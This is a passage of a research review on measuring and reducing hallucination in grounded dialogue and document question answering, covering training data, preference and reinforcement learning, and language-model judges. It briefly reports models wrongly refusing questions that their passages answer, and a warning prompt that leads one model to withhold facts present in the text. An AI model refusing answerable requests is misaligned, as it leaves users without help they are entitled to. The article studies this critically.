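| Adds something unverifiable | 19% | 5% | 37% |
| Doesn't address the question | 19% | 1% | 9% |
| Answers although the passages lack the answer | 10% | 21% | 29% |
| Refuses although the passages have it | 13% | 67% | 5% |

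All five types occur naturally, but in very different proportions, which also differ between the two natural samples. GPT-4o alone produced 186 of the 189 wrongful refusals, while most of Gemini's errors were answers it should have withheld. There may be no single natural mix to copy, and Cho and colleagues reasonably describe their balanced set as a stress test. Still, a detector's average score on that set should not be taken as the score it would get in use.

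GPT-4o wrote the original answers without trouble when it was given the right passage and the supporting words. Its later refusals suggest that it struggled when it had to find them among ten passages. Much of the faithfulness in this kind of data comes from what the pipeline shows the generator, so it is weak evidence of how the generator behaves on its own.

The errors also differ depending on which model wrote them. GPT-4o's irrelevant replies tended to be clearly off topic, while Gemini's gave a nearby fact from the same document. For example, one Gemini reply to a question about when a certain kind of monitoring begins gives the date the regulation takes effect. Detectors missed many more of Gemini's irrelevant replies. Cho and colleagues used both models for the test set to reduce the effect of these differences, but only GPT-4o for the training set. A small detector trained on that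 set had the highest overall accuracy of any they tested. As with FaithDial's critic, some of its accuracy could come from recognising how the data was made.

### Teaching a model facts it doesn't know

A reply written by a large model may contain facts that a smaller model has never learned. Several experiments have tested whether training on such facts teaches a model to make things up, but they did not give the model a source to work from.

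Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, 2024) estimated which factual questions Google's PaLM 2 could already answer by asking each one many times with different prompts. They then trained copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones, and once it had learned them, it got more of the other questions wrong. Training only on unknown facts gave a test accuracy of 37.5% when the researchers stopped early and 25.8% when they continued until the model had learned its training set. With facts the model already knew fairly well, the figures were 43.6% and 43.2%.

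In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) looked at what form the errors take. They changed the target answers only for the unfamiliar training questions. On new unfamiliar questions, the models' answers came to resemble those targets. The models guessed confidently if the targets were confident facts, and said "I don't know" more often if that was the target.

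Newer work, including the 2026 experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, mostly supports the first finding, though the harm seems to depend on the kind of new fact the model learns.

With a source, whether a fact is new to the model is only half of the question. The other half is whether the source contains it:

| | The source contains the fact | The source lacks the fact |
|---|---|---|
| **The model knows it** | A faithful reply, but the model could produce it without reading | The model learns to add things from memory, such as surfing's Olympic debut |
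| **The model doesn't know it** | The model can predict the reply only by reading the source | The model can only memorise the reply or learn to guess |

The closed-book experiments correspond most closely to the bottom right of the table. The Wizard's remark about a hidden cove nearby belongs there too, since no amount of reading or knowledge would let a model predict it. Facts in the bottom left, which are new to the model but present in the source, may be the best kind of training example because they reward the model for using the source. Removing every unfamiliar fact from a grounded dataset would therefore be a mistake. The facts to remove are those that the source doesn't support.

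No one has fully tested this reasoning, but some developers already act on part of it. When Liu and colleagues added search results to their training examples, they also kept a summary containing the answer. They explain that training a model to answer from passages that lack the answer could encourage hallucination.

Kang and colleagues' result probably carries over more directly. ChatQA's unanswerable examples use the same method, pairing questions that the available text can't answer with refusals, and so do FaithDial's fallback replies. However, a closed-book model has to identify what it can answer from its training, while a grounded model has to identify what the source contains, and improving one skill won't necessarily improve the other.

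### Rewarding faithful replies

Imitation treats every target reply as correct. An alternative is to show the model a better and a worse reply to the same conversation, known as preference data. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares the model being trained, $p_\theta$, with a frozen copy of its earlier self, $p_0$. With $x$ for the conversation and source, $y^+$ for the faithful reply and $y^-$ for the hallucinated one, the loss is

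$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the model may depart from its earlier self. The loss falls when the faithful reply gains probability relative to the hallucinated one. FaithDial's contrastive training had a similar aim.

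K-FinHallu pairs each hallucinated reply with a faithful one, so its data could be used for preference training, though Cho and colleagues used it to train detectors. The edits are minimal, so the two replies differ mainly in the error, which would be an advantage in preference training. With FaithDial's pairs, by contrast, a model could lower the loss partly by preferring the editors' style.

A preference pair still labels each reply as a whole, though most of its sentences may be fine. Mask-DPO, a 2025 method for reducing factual errors, instead labels each sentence so that training doesn't reward the false sentences in a preferred reply.

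Reinforcement learning allows finer control. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, studied small models that write out their reasoning before answering a question about a text. One model with 1.5 billion parameters gave a supported answer to 67.4% of questions about news articles, but only 6% of its reasoning passages were free of unsupported sentences. That figure rose to 39% when the researchers looked only at the steps most relevant to the answer.

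A model often reached a supported answer through unsupported steps, and a reward based only on the answer would reinforce those steps. Nie and colleagues report that such a reward made the reasoning less faithful.

The FaithRL method uses a classifier to check each sentence of the reasoning against the text. When the final answer is right, every supported sentence earns +1 and every unsupported one −1. When the classifier finds an unsupported sentence, the system cuts the reasoning just before it and has the model continue from there again. If the original attempt earns a reward $R$ and the new one earns $R'$, the shared beginning receives their average, $(R+R')/2$. To show where the reasoning went wrong, each ending receives the difference between its attempt's reward and that average, which is $-(R'-R)/2$ for the old ending and $+(R'-R)/2$ for the new one. For example, if the first attempt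 earns 0 and the second earns 1, the beginning gets 0.5, the old ending −0.5 and the new one +0.5.

These are the 1.5-billion-parameter model's averages over five question-answering datasets:

| Training | Answers supported by the text | Match with the correct answer (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| Imitating example answers | 69.7% | 47.3 |
| Imitating a larger model's output | 73.1% | 51.9 |
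| Reinforcement learning, reward for the answer only | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 |

In the fourth row, answers were supported more often after training but matched the correct answers less closely than before. CTRL's control tokens had involved a similar trade-off.

Rewarding supported sentences creates a similar problem, because a model can earn the reward by repeatedly restating the text. Nie and colleagues added a penalty for reasoning that contributes too little information. They also evaluated the final answers with a language-model judge rather than the classifier that gave the rewards, so their evidence of improvement is less circular than the evidence from FaithDial's critic.

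None of these questions is part of a conversation. In dialogue, the reward would also have to depend on the conversation, because otherwise it would favour models like those that failed CHARP.

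## Measuring faithfulness with language-model judges, 2022 to 2026

From about 2023, researchers increasingly graded replies by prompting a general-purpose large language model, called a language-model judge, instead of training a classifier. Unlike FaithDial's critic, a judge can take the conversation as input along with the source and the reply, and researchers can describe the grading criteria in plain English.

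### From claims to a verdict

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, shows how a judge can work. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, had people write 1,719 requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Each request comes with an instruction to answer from the document alone. One of the judge prompts sets out these steps:

1. Split the reply into sentences.
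2. Label each sentence as supported, contradictory, unsupported, or not in need of support. The last label covers opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers.
3. Copy out the passage that proves a "supported" or "contradictory" label. If no passage clearly does, label the sentence unsupported. Don't use world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial".

The reply passes if no sentence is contradictory or unsupported.

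The same procedure works for a conversation. In the surfing exchange, the Seeker, who is terrified of sharks, later asks about waves outside the ocean. According to the Wizard's new snippet, lakes and rivers can have waves suitable for surfing. Suppose a model replies: "Yes, you can surf on some lakes and rivers. I know sharks terrify you, so I hope that helps! People even surf on Lake Superior in winter."

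| Part of the reply | In the snippet? | In earlier turns? |
|---|---|---|
| People can surf on some lakes and rivers | Yes | No |
| Sharks terrify the Seeker | No | Yes |
| "I hope that helps!" | No factual claim | No factual claim |
| People surf on Lake Superior in winter | No | No |

The last claim is true, but neither text supports it. The reply also implies that lakes are free of sharks, which neither text supports. No sentence states this outright, so a judge that works sentence by sentence may never check it.

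Metrics differ in how they turn the judge's labels into a score. Some report the share of claims that are supported, which is two out of three here if earlier turns count as a source. FACTS Grounding, like AIS, fails the whole reply for one unsupported claim. Long replies are much more likely to fail under this rule. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being supported, a reply with five claims passes $0.98^5 = 90\%$ of the time, and one with twenty claims passes $0.98^{20} = 67\%$ of the time. Scores on long documents therefore can't be compared directly with scores on two-sentence dialogue replies.

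Judging a reply sentence by sentence instead of as a whole can greatly change a judge's accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts on three judges and compared the verdicts with human labels for about 400 replies, 87% of them grounded. GPT-4o accepted 94% of the ungrounded replies when it gave one verdict on the whole reply, but only 32% with the sentence-by-sentence prompt. It also rejected 17% of the grounded replies instead of 1%. Because most of the replies were grounded, its overall accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.5%. The same prompt was the best of the seven for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with a different one.

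### The definition is in the prompt

A language-model judge's definition of faithfulness comes mostly from its prompt, so a researcher can change it by editing a sentence, whereas a trained critic's definition comes from the labels in its training data.

*Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* includes the prompt its Claude judge used to evaluate FaithDial replies. The prompt tells the judge to accept factual claims supported by the knowledge snippet or by anything in the dialogue history, as well as "conversational filler" with no factual content. It also tells the judge to count broken or repetitive text as hallucination.

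Without its sentence about Lake Superior, the example reply is a partial hallucination under FaithDial's rules but faithful under the 2026 prompt. FaithDial's workers had to treat "acknowledging information from the Seeker" as unsupported, so "I know sharks terrify you" counts against the reply. They also had to look for unsupported feelings, so a strict worker could object to "I hope that helps!" as well. Under the 2026 prompt, the history supports the first remark and the second is filler. Each verdict is correct under its own definition of faithfulness. With the Lake Superior sentence included, the reply fails under both.

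The difference may have affected the published results. The model in the 2026 experiment was Dream, which has 7 billion parameters and refines a whole reply over several steps instead of writing it word by word. The researchers edited its weights to weaken internal patterns that they associate with hallucination. According to the critic, the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 74%. According to the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 93% to 50%. (The critic's figures for the full test set are 85.9% and 75.4%, so these rates may come from a smaller sample.)

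The two methods agree almost exactly on the original model but differ by 24 points on the edited one. Perhaps many of the edited model's replies contain content that only the newer prompt allows. The critic may have rejected good paraphrases, or Claude may have been too lenient. The judge's prompt also included the gold reply, which could have shifted its ratings in either direction. Human labels for the same replies would help separate these explanations. Both methods show an improvement, but the judge's 50% isn't comparable with the critic's rates from 2022.

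FACTS Grounding's prompt is also looser in that it exempts opinions. A judge following it could reasonably pass "I absolutely love to surf", although personal remarks of this kind were the largest class of hallucination in the 2022 audit. The exemption matters little for summaries of financial reports, but a researcher who used the prompt to evaluate dialogue could measure far fewer hallucinations in the same replies.

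### Small trained checkers

Running a large model on every reply is expensive, so some researchers have trained small models for this task instead. In 2024, Tang, Laban and Durrett released MiniCheck, which reads a document and a single claim and decides whether the document supports the claim. They had GPT-4 write training examples that require the checker to verify every fact in a claim and combine information from several sentences. They also assembled LLM-AggreFact, a collection of existing datasets with human labels, on which the best version of MiniCheck, with 770 million parameters, roughly matched GPT-4 at a tiny fraction of the cost.

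Small checkers often have trouble with long texts. In *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge*, Daitx and Amar (2025) tested models on questions from a study-abroad advising company. They tried a trained detector, HHEM-2.1, but left it out of their main results because its 512-token limit cut off the longer answers and sources. Developers can split the source into chunks, but Godbole and Jia found that a checker may then reject claims that combine facts from different chunks.

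Conversation is also difficult to check because a checker that takes one document and one claim can't interpret "I'd try it there instead" without knowing what "it" and "there" mean. An evaluator can first rewrite the reply as a sentence that makes sense on its own, but the rewrite can be wrong. Alternatively, the evaluator can add the conversation to the document, but then everything the Seeker has said counts as a source.

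A trained checker can still be the better choice for short snippets and familiar kinds of reply. In Kulkarni and colleagues' test on BEGIN's Wizard of Wikipedia replies, FaithDial's critic beat a judge built on GPT-4o mini. A fixed checker's scores also stay the same over time, whereas a judge that runs on a company's servers can change or disappear.

### How far judges agree with people

The most encouraging result for dialogue comes from CHARP, where Ghaddar and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo sort replies into the same seven categories their human annotators used. Agreement between GPT-4 Turbo and the annotators (kappa) was 0.89 on the easy version and 0.88 on the hard one. For replies from individual models, it ranged from 0.84 to 0.92, not far below the 0.88 to 0.97 that the annotators reached with each other. Agreement was highest for replies from Mixtral and ChatGPT and lowest for those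 from the weaker FLAN-T5.

The judge tended to misclassify false claims of ignorance, and replies that merged two facts into a false one, as the most severe kind of hallucination. A researcher who relied on it could therefore underestimate how often FaithDial's tendency toward "I don't know" replies leads to false claims of ignorance.

CHARP is also an easy test for a judge. The sources are very short, and the prompt gave two worked examples for most categories. The judge also saw the gold reply, which isn't available when a chatbot is talking to a real user.

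FACTS Grounding is closer to that situation. For the second version of the benchmark, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, compared possible judges with human ratings of 320 replies. Their published percentages imply that people had rated 252 of the replies as grounded and 68 as ungrounded. They also make it possible to work out how many mistakes each judge made, and its kappa:

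| Judge | Ungrounded replies caught, of 68 | Grounded replies rejected, of 252 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First version's judges and prompt** | | | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 3 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 29 | 0.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19 | 54 | 0.06 |
| **Second version's judges and prompt** | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 0.32 |

The newer judges are clearly better at finding ungrounded replies, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still missed about half of them. GPT-5 caught two thirds but wrongly rejected more than a quarter of the grounded replies. A judge that accepted every reply would have agreed with people 78.8% of the time, more often than either model did. Cheng and colleagues chose these two models for their macro-averaged F1 scores of about 65, which weight grounded and ungrounded replies equally. Some of the disagreement may come from the people, since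 long replies contain many details that they could overlook or disagree about.

*FaithBench*, which Bao and colleagues published in 2024, is a deliberately harder test made up of summaries on which the leading detectors, including a GPT-4o judge, disagreed. Even the best detectors had an accuracy of around 50% on it. This figure is a poor guide to their accuracy on ordinary replies, because a set built from disagreements leaves out the cases that every detector gets right. The result suggests that asking several judges and keeping only the unanimous verdicts would leave the difficult cases unsolved.

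Judges may also favour their own model family. In the first version of FACTS Grounding, models rated their own replies 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. Jacovi and colleagues averaged the scores of three judges from different companies to reduce this effect. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) cites a study that documented twelve kinds of judge bias, including a preference for longer answers and sensitivity to the order in which answers appear.

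The judges' differences in strictness are much larger than their self-preference. On the 860 public requests, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted an average of 83.6% of the replies from nine models, while GPT-4o accepted 67.9% of the same replies. Averaging the judges' scores gives a steadier ranking, but how high the scores are still depends on which judges the researchers chose.

### How recent models score

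Cheng and colleagues published results for 15 models in December 2025. Developers have released newer models since, so the table below isn't a ranking of the models available at the end of 2026. The second column of scores comes from a separate test in the same suite, in which models answer factual questions from memory.

| Model | Grounded in the document | Correct from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
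| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (thinking) | 61.8% | 29.0% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Newer models were not always more faithful. Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro on grounding, although it answered far more questions correctly from memory, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Flash did as well as GPT-5 on grounding, despite answering far fewer questions correctly from memory.

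The two judges come from the Gemini and GPT families, as do the four highest-scoring models. If one judge favors models from its own family by about 3 points, their average across both judges rises by only 1.5 points. Unless the newer judges are more biased than the old ones, this effect is too small to explain why Claude 4.5 Opus is 7 points behind.

Subtracting these scores from 100 doesn't give a reliable hallucination rate, because the judges make too many mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro's score, for example, doesn't mean that 31% of its replies contained hallucinations. On the 320 test replies, the judges accepted an average of 78% of the grounded ones and 42% of the ungrounded ones. If the judges' error rates were the same for every model, scores would range from about 42% for a model that always hallucinated to about 78% for one that never did. But o3 scored below that range, so either the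 error rates differ between models or o3 lost points for replies that didn't answer the request.

A change of judges can also be mistaken for a change in the models. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page lists Google's self-reported score of 87.8% for a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, apparently from the judges used in the benchmark's first version. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 74.2% on the second version, which uses the same requests. The preview may have differed a little from the final model, but the second version's stricter judges probably account for most of the nearly 14-point drop.

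These requests are all single turns; in conversations, scores vary widely with the task. None of the five models tested on MTRAG's human conversations had an automatic faithfulness score above 0.76. *SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures for an assistant that answers questions about a predictive model. The assistant, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, calls a function, such as one that returns the prediction for a patient's heart rate, and then puts the output into words. Its replies were faithful to that output 93.6% of the time in one domain and 91.5% in another.

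A small model can do this well because the function's output is short and already answers the question. Nguyen and colleagues score the choice of function separately. The test sets also contain only 71 questions altogether, so the difference between the two domains means little.

### Why faithfulness needs a second score

A judge that checks only for unsupported claims will accept a reply that makes hardly any claims. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The reply "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" would pass this check, but it doesn't give the reasons the user asked for.

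FACTS Grounding therefore has an eligibility check, in which judges decide whether a reply adequately addresses the request. A reply that fails the check counts as inaccurate even if the document supports every word. In the first version, the check lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

The check is lenient. In its first version, a reply failed only if all three judges found it inadequate. On a test set of 450 replies, the judges seem to have missed 63%, 74% and 81% of the inadequate ones. Requiring all three to agree would therefore have caught at most 19%, the share caught by the most lenient judge. The check removes some of the emptiest replies, but it doesn't measure how useful the others are.

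Refusals show the problem most clearly. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, inserted invented facts into the novels of Honoré de Balzac and asked models 30 questions about the text. Some of the questions had answers in the text, some required an inference, and others tested whether the model would make something up. The models answered with an ordinary prompt and with a "don't make it up" prompt, which told them to say they didn't know if the answer wasn't in the text. These are the scores with each model's longest possible input, before and after the added warning:

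| Model | Finds stated facts | Makes inferences | Avoids fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% → 97% | 98% → 99% | 86% → 86% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 89% → 72% | 88% → 68% | 73% → 90% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 68% → 67% | 48% → 48% | 78% → 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99% → 97% | 92% → 94% | 84% → 87% |
| A model that always refuses | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The last row isn't part of the experiment but follows from the scoring, in which 100% means no fabrications. A program that only prints "I don't know" would beat every model in the table if they were judged by the last column alone.

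With the warning, GPT-5-mini fabricated much less but also failed to report many facts that were in the text. Whether this was a good trade depends on how the three scores are weighted. With equal weights, the warning lowers the model's average from 83.3% to 76.7% at full length but raises it from 88.8% to 90.7% over all the lengths tested, because the model lost much less accuracy on shorter texts. The other three models hardly reacted, so such warnings do not always make models refuse too much. GPT-5-mini also graded the answers and may have favoured its own, though having an answer key left less room for bias.

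Roig avoids judges by starting from the answers. A program fills a database with invented facts, such as which clauses each of a company's leases contains and which it lacks, and then produces the documents from templates. The database therefore shows which questions have answers in the documents, which had been hard to guarantee in synthetic conversations. Roig tested 33 models and concluded that finding facts in the documents and not inventing facts are distinct abilities, since some models were good at the first and poor at the second. This kind of scoring suits questions with short, fixed answers but would be hard to apply to a conversational reply, such as one that sympathises with a Seeker about sharks.

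Models can also rank differently on relevance and faithfulness. In Daitx and Amar's test, Gemini models were the most faithful to the reference material, while Claude models gave the most relevant answers. An open-weight model from OpenAI ranked among the most relevant but was the least faithful, often adding plausible requirements that the references didn't mention. A student asking which documents to prepare for a visa could be misled by such an answer because it is clearly on topic.

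In dialogue, a second score should also cover whether the reply uses what the user said earlier, which the models trained on FaithDial did poorly. Nguyen and colleagues measured this separately on questions that depended on earlier turns, and found that the assistant used those turns coherently in 90.9% of cases in one domain and 94.7% in the other.
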